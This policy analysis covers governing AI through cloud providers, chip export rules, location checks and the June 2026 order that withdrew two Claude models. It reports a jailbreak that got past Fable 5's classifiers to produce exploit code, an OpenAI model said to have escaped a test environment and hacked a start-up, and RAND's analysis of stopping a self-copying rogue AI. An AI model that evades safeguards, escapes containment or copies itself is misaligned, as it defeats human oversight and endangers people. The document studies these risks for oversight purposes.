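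A fail-closed design would stop the weapon whenever the link is cut. An enemy jammer could then bring down every drone in range, and few commanders would accept that in a long war. The case for the design is strongest for drones that attack vehicles or people near civilians, where the operator's final check may save someone, and weakest for an interceptor chasing an unmanned Shahed over farmland. If the interceptor stops, the Shahed flies on to a city. If the interceptor continues for a few seconds without its pilot, the most likely harm is wreckage in a field.

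## Cloud providers and chip sellers as enforcers of AI rules

Stopping an AI model in training is far less dangerous than cutting the link to a drone in flight, because the chips go idle and the developer keeps its last saved copy. This makes rented computing an attractive place to enforce rules on AI. Since 2023, researchers have proposed that cloud providers check who their largest customers are, report very large training runs and refuse service to developers that break the law. The US government has been trying to turn parts of this idea into regulation since 2021. By early December 2026, its main rule in effect restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres and did not address the safety of model training.

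### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Developers make AI models from training data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can copy them in private. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that compute suits regulation better because it is:

- **Detectable.** A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips in big buildings with heavy power lines. Each chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, uses roughly as much electricity as an American home.
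- **Excludable.** A supplier can withhold chips from a customer.
- **Quantifiable.** An inspector can count the chips and the hours they ran.

Compute also comes from few suppliers, so a regulator can watch many developers by dealing with a handful of companies.

Regulators have finer control over chips rented through the cloud than over chips that are sold. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that nobody can recall a chip after exporting it or control what its new owner does with it. A cloud provider can limit or end a customer's use at any time.

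The argument for compute governance is strongest before and during training, because a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can easily copy, and can often run on far fewer chips than the developer needed to train it. A cloud provider that stops a training run near its end prevents the developer from finishing on those chips, but the developer may already have copied the nearly finished model elsewhere.

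### What cloud providers would do

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. Governments already use airlines this way, requiring them to record who their passengers are, check their identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. Cloud providers would have four roles:

1. **Securing systems.** The provider protects its customers' models, algorithms and training data from thieves, and its data centres from attacks that could shut down services built on AI.
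2. **Keeping records.** It stores basic information about who used how much compute, which helps investigators trace an incident afterwards.
3. **Verifying.** It checks customers' identities and some facts about their work, such as whether a training run is above a legal threshold.
4. **Enforcing.** It limits or refuses compute to a developer without a required licence, or shuts down a system that is spreading like a computer worm.

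Reporting to the government is a separate duty from keeping records. In many cases the cloud provider would give the government its records only in response to a warrant or another legal demand, but a regulator could require it to report very large training runs unprompted.

Customers already want providers to fill the first role, since no developer wants its model stolen. The fourth is the most contentious, and Heim and colleagues expect providers to take it on only in some cases.

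Egan and Heim propose customer checks that set out the second and third roles in detail. The checks are modeled on know-your-customer rules in banking, which help to catch money launderers. A provider would identify any customer whose use of compute passed a threshold, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could then order the provider to deny those customers access. A unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and adjust the threshold as training became more efficient.

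Checking that each customer is a real legal entity could also, Egan and Heim note, stop an AI system from renting servers to make copies of itself.

### What a $139 million bill reveals

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^26 operations, and each chip it rents performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second.

- The run needs 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
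- On 25,000 chips, that takes about 2,780 hours, or 116 days.
- At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $139 million.

Any provider would notice such a customer. It knows the name on the account, who pays, which chips the customer uses and when. But it can't calculate the number of operations from the bill, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second might be capable of 10^15, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. From the rated speed and the chip time used, the provider can work out a ceiling of 2.5×10^26 operations. If the developer's software might use anywhere from a quarter to half of the chips' capacity, the true figure is between about 6×10^25 and 1.25×10^26, so the provider can't tell whether it exceeds a 10^26 threshold.

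Egan and Heim say providers can easily work out total operations from chip-hours. Chip-hours do give the maximum number of operations the chips could have performed, but a developer near the threshold could dispute any estimate of the actual number. A legal limit set in chip-hours, adjusted for the type of chip, would leave less to dispute.

The bill also doesn't show what the chips were doing. A company that ran a popular chatbot on 25,000 chips for 116 days would receive the same one. The provider can learn more from basic technical data about how its hardware is being used:

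| Question | From the bill alone | With basic technical data |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The name on the account, which may belong to a reseller or shell company | The same |
| How much computing did it do? | A ceiling | A closer estimate |
| Was it training a model or serving users? | Unknown | Probably clear |
| What data did it train the model on? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Did it test the model for dangerous abilities? | Unknown | Unknown |

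Heim and colleagues accept that answering the last two questions currently requires access to the customer's code and data, but they hope confidential computing will change this. In confidential computing, the chip runs a program in a sealed area of memory and signs a statement identifying that program. A developer could then prove that it had run a particular safety test without showing the provider its model. This needs more research, and the signed statement would not show that the test was a good one.

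A report triggered by completed operations would also arrive only when the model is finished, because the run in the example reaches 10^26 operations on its last day. The developer has to reserve 25,000 chips months earlier, so a regulator that wants time to ask questions should make that reservation the trigger, even though some reservations will turn out to be for chatbots.

A developer could also split a training run among three providers, training for 39 days with the first, then moving the saved model to the second and finishing with the third. Each provider would bill about $46 million and see only one-third of the run. Egan and Heim want providers to share information, and ask the government to explain how they can do so without breaking antitrust law.

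### American rules since 2021

The first American attempt to enlist cloud providers was aimed at foreign hackers, who had been renting American servers to attack American targets. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules that would make American cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the plan to AI. Providers would have to report foreign customers who trained powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. American developers had to report their own training runs above 10^26 operations.

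In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the cloud provisions of both orders. The rule would have required providers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to report a relevant training run within 15 days of learning about it. It would also have let Commerce bar providers from serving particular foreign customers.

The proposal was broader than the researchers wanted because it had no minimum size. A student in Nairobi with a small account would have had to show identification, while Egan and Heim's threshold would have exempted that student. The proposal was also narrower because it did not cover American customers, so a provider would not have had to report a reckless developer in California. Heim and colleagues wanted to add domestic customers who use compute on the scale of frontier models.

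Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. His own 2021 order survived, but the Commerce Department appears never to have finalized the customer-identification rule. American cloud providers therefore still have no general duty to identify who rents their chips.

Commerce had meanwhile tried to control chips and models worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published five days before Biden left office, revised the export controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The framework would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing requirements.

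Industry and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. A briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that most of the rule remained in the regulations until November 2026. For eighteen months, exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

### How Commerce regulated rented chips

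Throughout this time, a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent one in another country. Commerce did not consider cloud services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled technology if its use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Senator McCormick's office (2025), announcing a matching Senate bill, quoted the view that existing law gave Commerce no authority to require such licences.

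Commerce acted before the Senate. Because its authority over renting was doubtful, it regulated the export of the chips that companies would later rent out. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) connects the rule with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies this kind of access.

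"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, a score calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed in the earlier example, 760 chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations but less than six weeks for one of 10^24. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the proposals about frontier models would.

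The rule closes some gaps that the researchers had worried about. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work among several sites. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements could be challenged. Companies can send comments until 19 January, but the rule applies in the meantime.

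Chips that never leave the United States seem to fall outside the rule, because the licence requirement applies to exports and later transfers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) likewise locates the problem in data centres in third countries. It adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although Commerce issued it.

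The rule has a more basic limit as a tool for AI oversight, because it depends on where a customer's parent company is and how much compute the customer rents. A careless French laboratory doesn't need the licensed supplier that a careful Chinese one does. The government designed this rule to slow China down, though export law can serve other purposes, as in the June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline.

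### Checking where chips are

Licences do little good if buyers then smuggle the chips to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged such smuggling at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to detect diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

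The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and location checks by ping. In a ping check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 500 km from the server.

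Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be across the border in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so they can't make a distant chip appear to be nearby without extracting its key.

A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because ordinary network congestion can also delay replies. A chip disconnected from the internet doesn't reply, which is a reason to send an inspector but doesn't show where the chip is. Even when a chip is where it should be, a customer in Shanghai can still use it remotely. Location checks therefore complement the rule on remote access but can't replace it.

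The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm Foster's account, but its later conduct supports him. On 30 November the company said it would require neoclouds (smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use software that can track processors for American government audits.

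The bill lets Commerce choose the method, so the checks may be much weaker than pings. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits need only be "periodic". A smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can borrow chips for the day or move incriminating ones out. Rehman aptly compares these audits with nuclear inspections, which rely on surprise. Commerce would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

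The Chip Security Act may soon become law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that one of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and also deals with Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. Congress had not voted on the package by 4 December.

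### Privacy

Customers who rent servers don't expect the provider to report on them. Heim and colleagues reply that the basic checks use information providers already hold for billing, and that only a few large companies would be above the threshold. They add that European data protection law mainly protects people, not companies. This answers the objection well if the provider only reports that a company used 25,000 chips for 116 days, but less well for closer verification, which would involve the customer's code and data and would create the kind of built-in inspection point that spies exploited in telephone networks.

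Location checks raise a similar concern. A ping reveals only a distance, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the checks, says pings protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. Buyers abroad still have to trust that the software answering the ping does nothing else and that no later update will change that. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. A law requiring location checks is unlikely to reassure a company that already fears such features.

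### Developers with their own chips, and suppliers abroad

A developer that owns its data centres has no outside cloud provider to enforce the rules on it. This is a large gap, because Google, Meta and SpaceX all train models on their own chips. Heim and colleagues would treat such companies as compute providers, with no exemption for internal use. Google's cloud business would then have to report on Google's AI researchers, even though both work for the same chief executive.

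That amounts to self-reporting, which the scheme was meant to improve on. An outside check is possible because other companies sold Google its chips or made them to its design. A regulator could compare the number of chips delivered with the number of chip-hours the company reports. If a company received 100,000 chips and accounted for only 60,000, the regulator could ask it to explain the difference. Chip sellers and manufacturers are therefore useful to oversight mainly because they have records on companies that no cloud provider can monitor.

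If American cloud providers demand identification, a developer can rent from a foreign provider that doesn't. Egan and Heim argue in response that most large cloud providers are American, and both papers call for other countries to adopt the same rules. The November rule is a faster but less friendly method, because it applies to American chips in foreign data centres regardless of local law. Any foreign cloud provider that wants more Nvidia chips has a strong reason to comply.

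This works as long as those clouds need American chips. Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that completely banning Chinese cloud access would drive customers away from American companies and push China towards its own suppliers. When Congress moved in July to put the three chip bills into the defence bill, Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Huawei's chips are still a small share of the world total, so the danger of losing this leverage is some years away. But a regulator cannot use American chip exports both to hold China back and to persuade Chinese developers to accept safety rules, because a company that can't get the chips has nothing to gain by complying.

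### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the model in the earlier example after two years with an eighth of the compute. The cost would fall from $139 million to about $17 million, and 3,100 chips could complete the training in 116 days.

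Egan and Heim propose a threshold that the government reviews regularly. Lowering it to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability would bring in more customers every year, until the checks covered universities and ordinary businesses. Keeping it high would limit the burden but let through models as capable as the frontier models of two years earlier. The high threshold is easier to defend, because the largest developers usually spend their efficiency gains on better models, so new abilities tend to appear first in the most expensive training runs. It gives a government early warning of those abilities and perhaps a year or two to prepare before they become cheap, but it does not stop them from spreading.

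The threshold also misses harm done with finished models. Egan and Heim exclude running models from their scheme. Heim and colleagues include it, but a criminal who downloads a capable model and runs it on a few dozen chips will look like any other small customer.

### Rivals and affiliates

Cloud providers that rent compute to competitors have a conflict of interest, and they would have the same conflict when carrying out these checks. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to report on their rivals, on their own laboratories and on developers in which they have invested billions of dollars. Even an honest provider would learn from the checks when a competitor was about to begin a large training run.

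Heim and colleagues acknowledge the competition concerns but expect the effect to be limited, because the rules would apply only to providers with large AI data centres and to customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more. This addresses the worry about burdens on small companies but not the conflict of interest, which is greatest among the large companies the rules would cover.

Providers have a financial reason not to enforce the rules even when the customer is not a rival. A provider that refuses the developer in the example gives up $139 million, and one that investigates a profitable customer may find that it has to refuse them. Chip sellers have the same conflict of interest. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier export bill, and Nvidia is now supplying the software the government would use to track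 Nvidia's customers.

The remedy is to give providers as little discretion as possible. They should report the same few figures for every customer above the threshold, including their own laboratories, to an agency that keeps the figures confidential from competitors. The agency, not the provider, should decide whom to refuse, as under the Wire Act. Fines for failing to report would have to exceed the profit from a large customer, which at these prices means tens of millions of dollars for a single training run.

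## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

In June 2026 Amazon warned the US government about a risk in an AI system made by Anthropic, one of its cloud customers, and left officials to decide how to respond. This is roughly what researchers want cloud providers to do. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Fable 5, the one on general sale, stayed offline until July.

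### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was available to everyone, as Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), announced the same day. Fable 5 had extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block anything resembling a cyberattack.

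A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. Amazon's researchers found one that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak by phone.

### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

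The administration then called Anthropic at about 1 p.m. Washington time, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials told the company to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and Commerce set a 90-minute deadline, according to Fortune (2026).

Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. They had asked the National Security Agency to look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Amodei asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw anything. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

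The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. At 9:26 p.m. Amazon reported in a notice, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions". Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that the government had never before indicated that it considered Fable's export a threat. White House officials described the order as a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Both accounts can be true if officials spent those hours asking on that Friday alone.

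Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. One told Fox Business that the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

### Why a limit on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

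Commerce normally controls exports through public rules that apply to every seller of a product. An is-informed letter lets it privately impose a licence requirement on one company, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip firms about particular Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter was broader, covering every foreign national in the world.

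Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, according to the Bloomberg story *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (NewsTimes, 2026). He told Anthropic it needed a licence "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

The order applied to people inside the United States through a doctrine called the deemed export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Chicago on a work visa but not a Canadian colleague with a green card. Anthropic can't distinguish between the two using an internet address or a credit card.

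Many requests also come from software. If a company builds Fable 5 into its sales system, Anthropic deals with the company's account, not the employee who typed the question. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), identified this as a core difficulty in complying with such orders.

Even a very good nationality check would have left Anthropic at risk of violating the order. If ten million foreigners had tried to use the models and the check had stopped 99.9% of them, the 10,000 who got through would each have been a possible violation. Anthropic had no such check, and the order took effect immediately, so switching off both models was the only safe way to obey it.

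The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem (Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

### Eighteen days of negotiation

On Sunday 14 June more than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Commerce officials arranged to meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff the next day. By then an administration official had told Axios that "the immediate crisis was averted" (*They screwed us*, 2026).

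On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and who could decide to restore access. They requested answers by 26 June in a letter that the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026).

On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. This whitelist solved the nationality problem by approving whole organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained barred, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited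 return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Cybersecurity News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that a third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic still planned to coordinate with the government before giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, so officials kept some influence over that model without a formal order.

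Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised government testers more access to important models before release, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Some of this extended Anthropic's existing work with the government.

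### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, made the fullest public case for the order. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei had refused to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*.

Officials were also worried about China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* raised the possibility of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Semafor later reported that the government thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. This reportedly referred to a South Korean telecommunications company.

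The worry about China fits the order better than the jailbreak does. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can, and Mythos 5 lacked the classifiers that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. Fear of Chinese access would explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5 and targeted foreigners, but not why he barred the British.

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The statement did not mention the exploit code, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. By then the company had found that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude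 Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

These tests come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from the result, but anyone who has Amazon's report can repeat them. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also objected more broadly that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the government could recall every advanced model on the market. A workable rule would have to depend on severity, and Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily an attacker can use them, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure if weaker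 models can do the same things.

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by calling an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe you "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release" (Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic's description helps explain why officials were alarmed, but it doesn't show that this jailbreak unlocked the dangerous abilities.

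Others suspected a political motive, since Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court for designating it a supply-chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials' worries about such models extended beyond Anthropic.

On the public evidence, the order was out of proportion to the jailbreak. The National Security Agency may have known something that would change this judgement, but the government has not published any such evidence. It lifted the controls after Anthropic added a classifier, but that doesn't show whether the order was proportionate, because officials would have done the same whether the flaw was serious or they just wanted a reason to end the controls.

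### Did Commerce have the authority?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". Much depends on what exactly Anthropic exports when a foreigner uses its model:

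- **The weights.** These numbers are the model itself, so they fit export law best. But they stay on the servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly.
- **The answers.** The regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The letter, however, restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone build.
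- **Access to the running model.** The order had to cover this to reach ordinary users, and it is the hardest to defend. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export.

Commerce's best argument for treating access as an export is probably that a rival could copy much of a model's ability by questioning it, a process called distillation, so access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's reply a deemed export.

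The order's worldwide scope is another weakness. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreigner. The four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies.

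No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down, then dropped the case once access returned. One of the company's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

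The opponents have the better argument on access. Commerce's November rule on foreign data centres supports them, because it avoids regulating remote access directly. But a legally doubtful order can still work. Anthropic faced criminal penalties for disobeying, and a lawsuit would have taken longer than the negotiations did.

### What users lost

The known harm is modest. Legion said each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. This claim is hard to accept at face value, since the model had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's previous best general model, Claude Opus 4.8, was still available. Companies whose software switched automatically to the newest model were more likely to be interrupted.

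Axios reported that the loss of the models had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. But the effect was probably limited, because Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. The same order could have done far more damage a year after release, when businesses would have built products around the models and dismantled whatever they used before.

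The longer-lasting damage may be to trust in American suppliers. European officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington. Farrell and Newman expected this reaction from states that depend on a chokepoint another state controls.

### Models that nobody can recall

The episode shows that a government can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening. Anthropic kept the weights and, outside its own services, sold Fable 5 only through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Commerce wrote to Anthropic, and Anthropic told Amazon. The recall was also easy to reverse, because the model stayed intact on the servers and Anthropic could restore it a day after the controls ended.

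But Anthropic cooperated. If a developer refused, the government would need to order each cloud provider to act. That would work only against developers that rent their computing. In July two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked a start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A statute could at least settle who may give such an order and on what evidence, questions the June letter left to one cabinet secretary.

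No order can recall a model whose developer has published the weights. Anyone may have downloaded them, copied them to other machines and removed the safeguards, and the developer has no list of who did. The weights of the Kimi K2 models are published, and one of these models reproduced Amazon's findings in Anthropic's tests. Withdrawing Fable 5 would therefore have done little to stop an attacker from using that technique.

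Recalling a hosted model can still delay the spread of abilities that downloadable models lack, but not for long. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best downloadable model about three months behind the best closed ones on general benchmarks. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. With a gap that size, abilities that first appeared in Fable 5 in June 2026 would be available for download around the end of the year.

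If a dangerous AI system had already copied itself onto computers around the world, a government might consider shutting down the internet to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research institute RAND, concludes that a global shutdown would be extremely difficult and probably incomplete, because the internet has so many alternative routes and so many owners in different countries. A shutdown would also cut off hospitals, banks and emergency services, along with the people trying to deal with the AI.

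Even a successful shutdown would only slow the system's spread, and people would still have to remove it from every infected machine without the internet to coordinate them. Vermeer found no reliable technical remedy for an AI that has spread this far. He recommends that governments and companies plan together before a crisis, and puts the most weight on preventing such a spread.

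## Suppliers that set conditions: Microsoft, Anthropic and SpaceX

Prevention depends partly on rules about who may use AI and for what. Governments have been slow to write these rules, so some existing limits come from suppliers' terms. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off part of an Israeli intelligence unit's cloud service. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and lost its military business. In May Elon Musk said that SpaceX could take back the chips it rents to Anthropic.

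| | Microsoft | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | An Israeli military intelligence unit | The Pentagon | Anthropic |
| Condition | No mass surveillance of civilians | No lethal autonomous warfare, no mass surveillance of Americans | No AI that harms humanity |
| How the supplier could detect a breach | Billing records, staff and journalists, but not the customer's files | Partners and press reports, but not the Pentagon's prompts | Probably chip use and public reports |
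| What it withdrew or threatened to withdraw | Some storage and AI services | Permission for the two uses | The rented chips |
| Who could appeal | The unit, to Microsoft or under its contract | The Pentagon could renegotiate or switch; Anthropic could sue over the Pentagon's response | Anthropic, under a contract whose full terms are not public |

### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, was storing huge numbers of recorded phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources in the unit told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes.

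Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products that year, after protests by its own staff, and said in May that it had found no evidence that the products had harmed people in Gaza. For the second review, Microsoft and an outside law firm examined the company's own accounts, emails and contracts, because Microsoft does not read its customers' files. The reviewers found that Israel's defence ministry was renting storage in the Netherlands and using AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's story. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled certain storage and AI subscriptions. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not check because of its privacy promises.

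A cloud company's records have the same weakness here as with training runs. Microsoft could see how much data the unit stored, but not whether the data was phone calls or payroll records.

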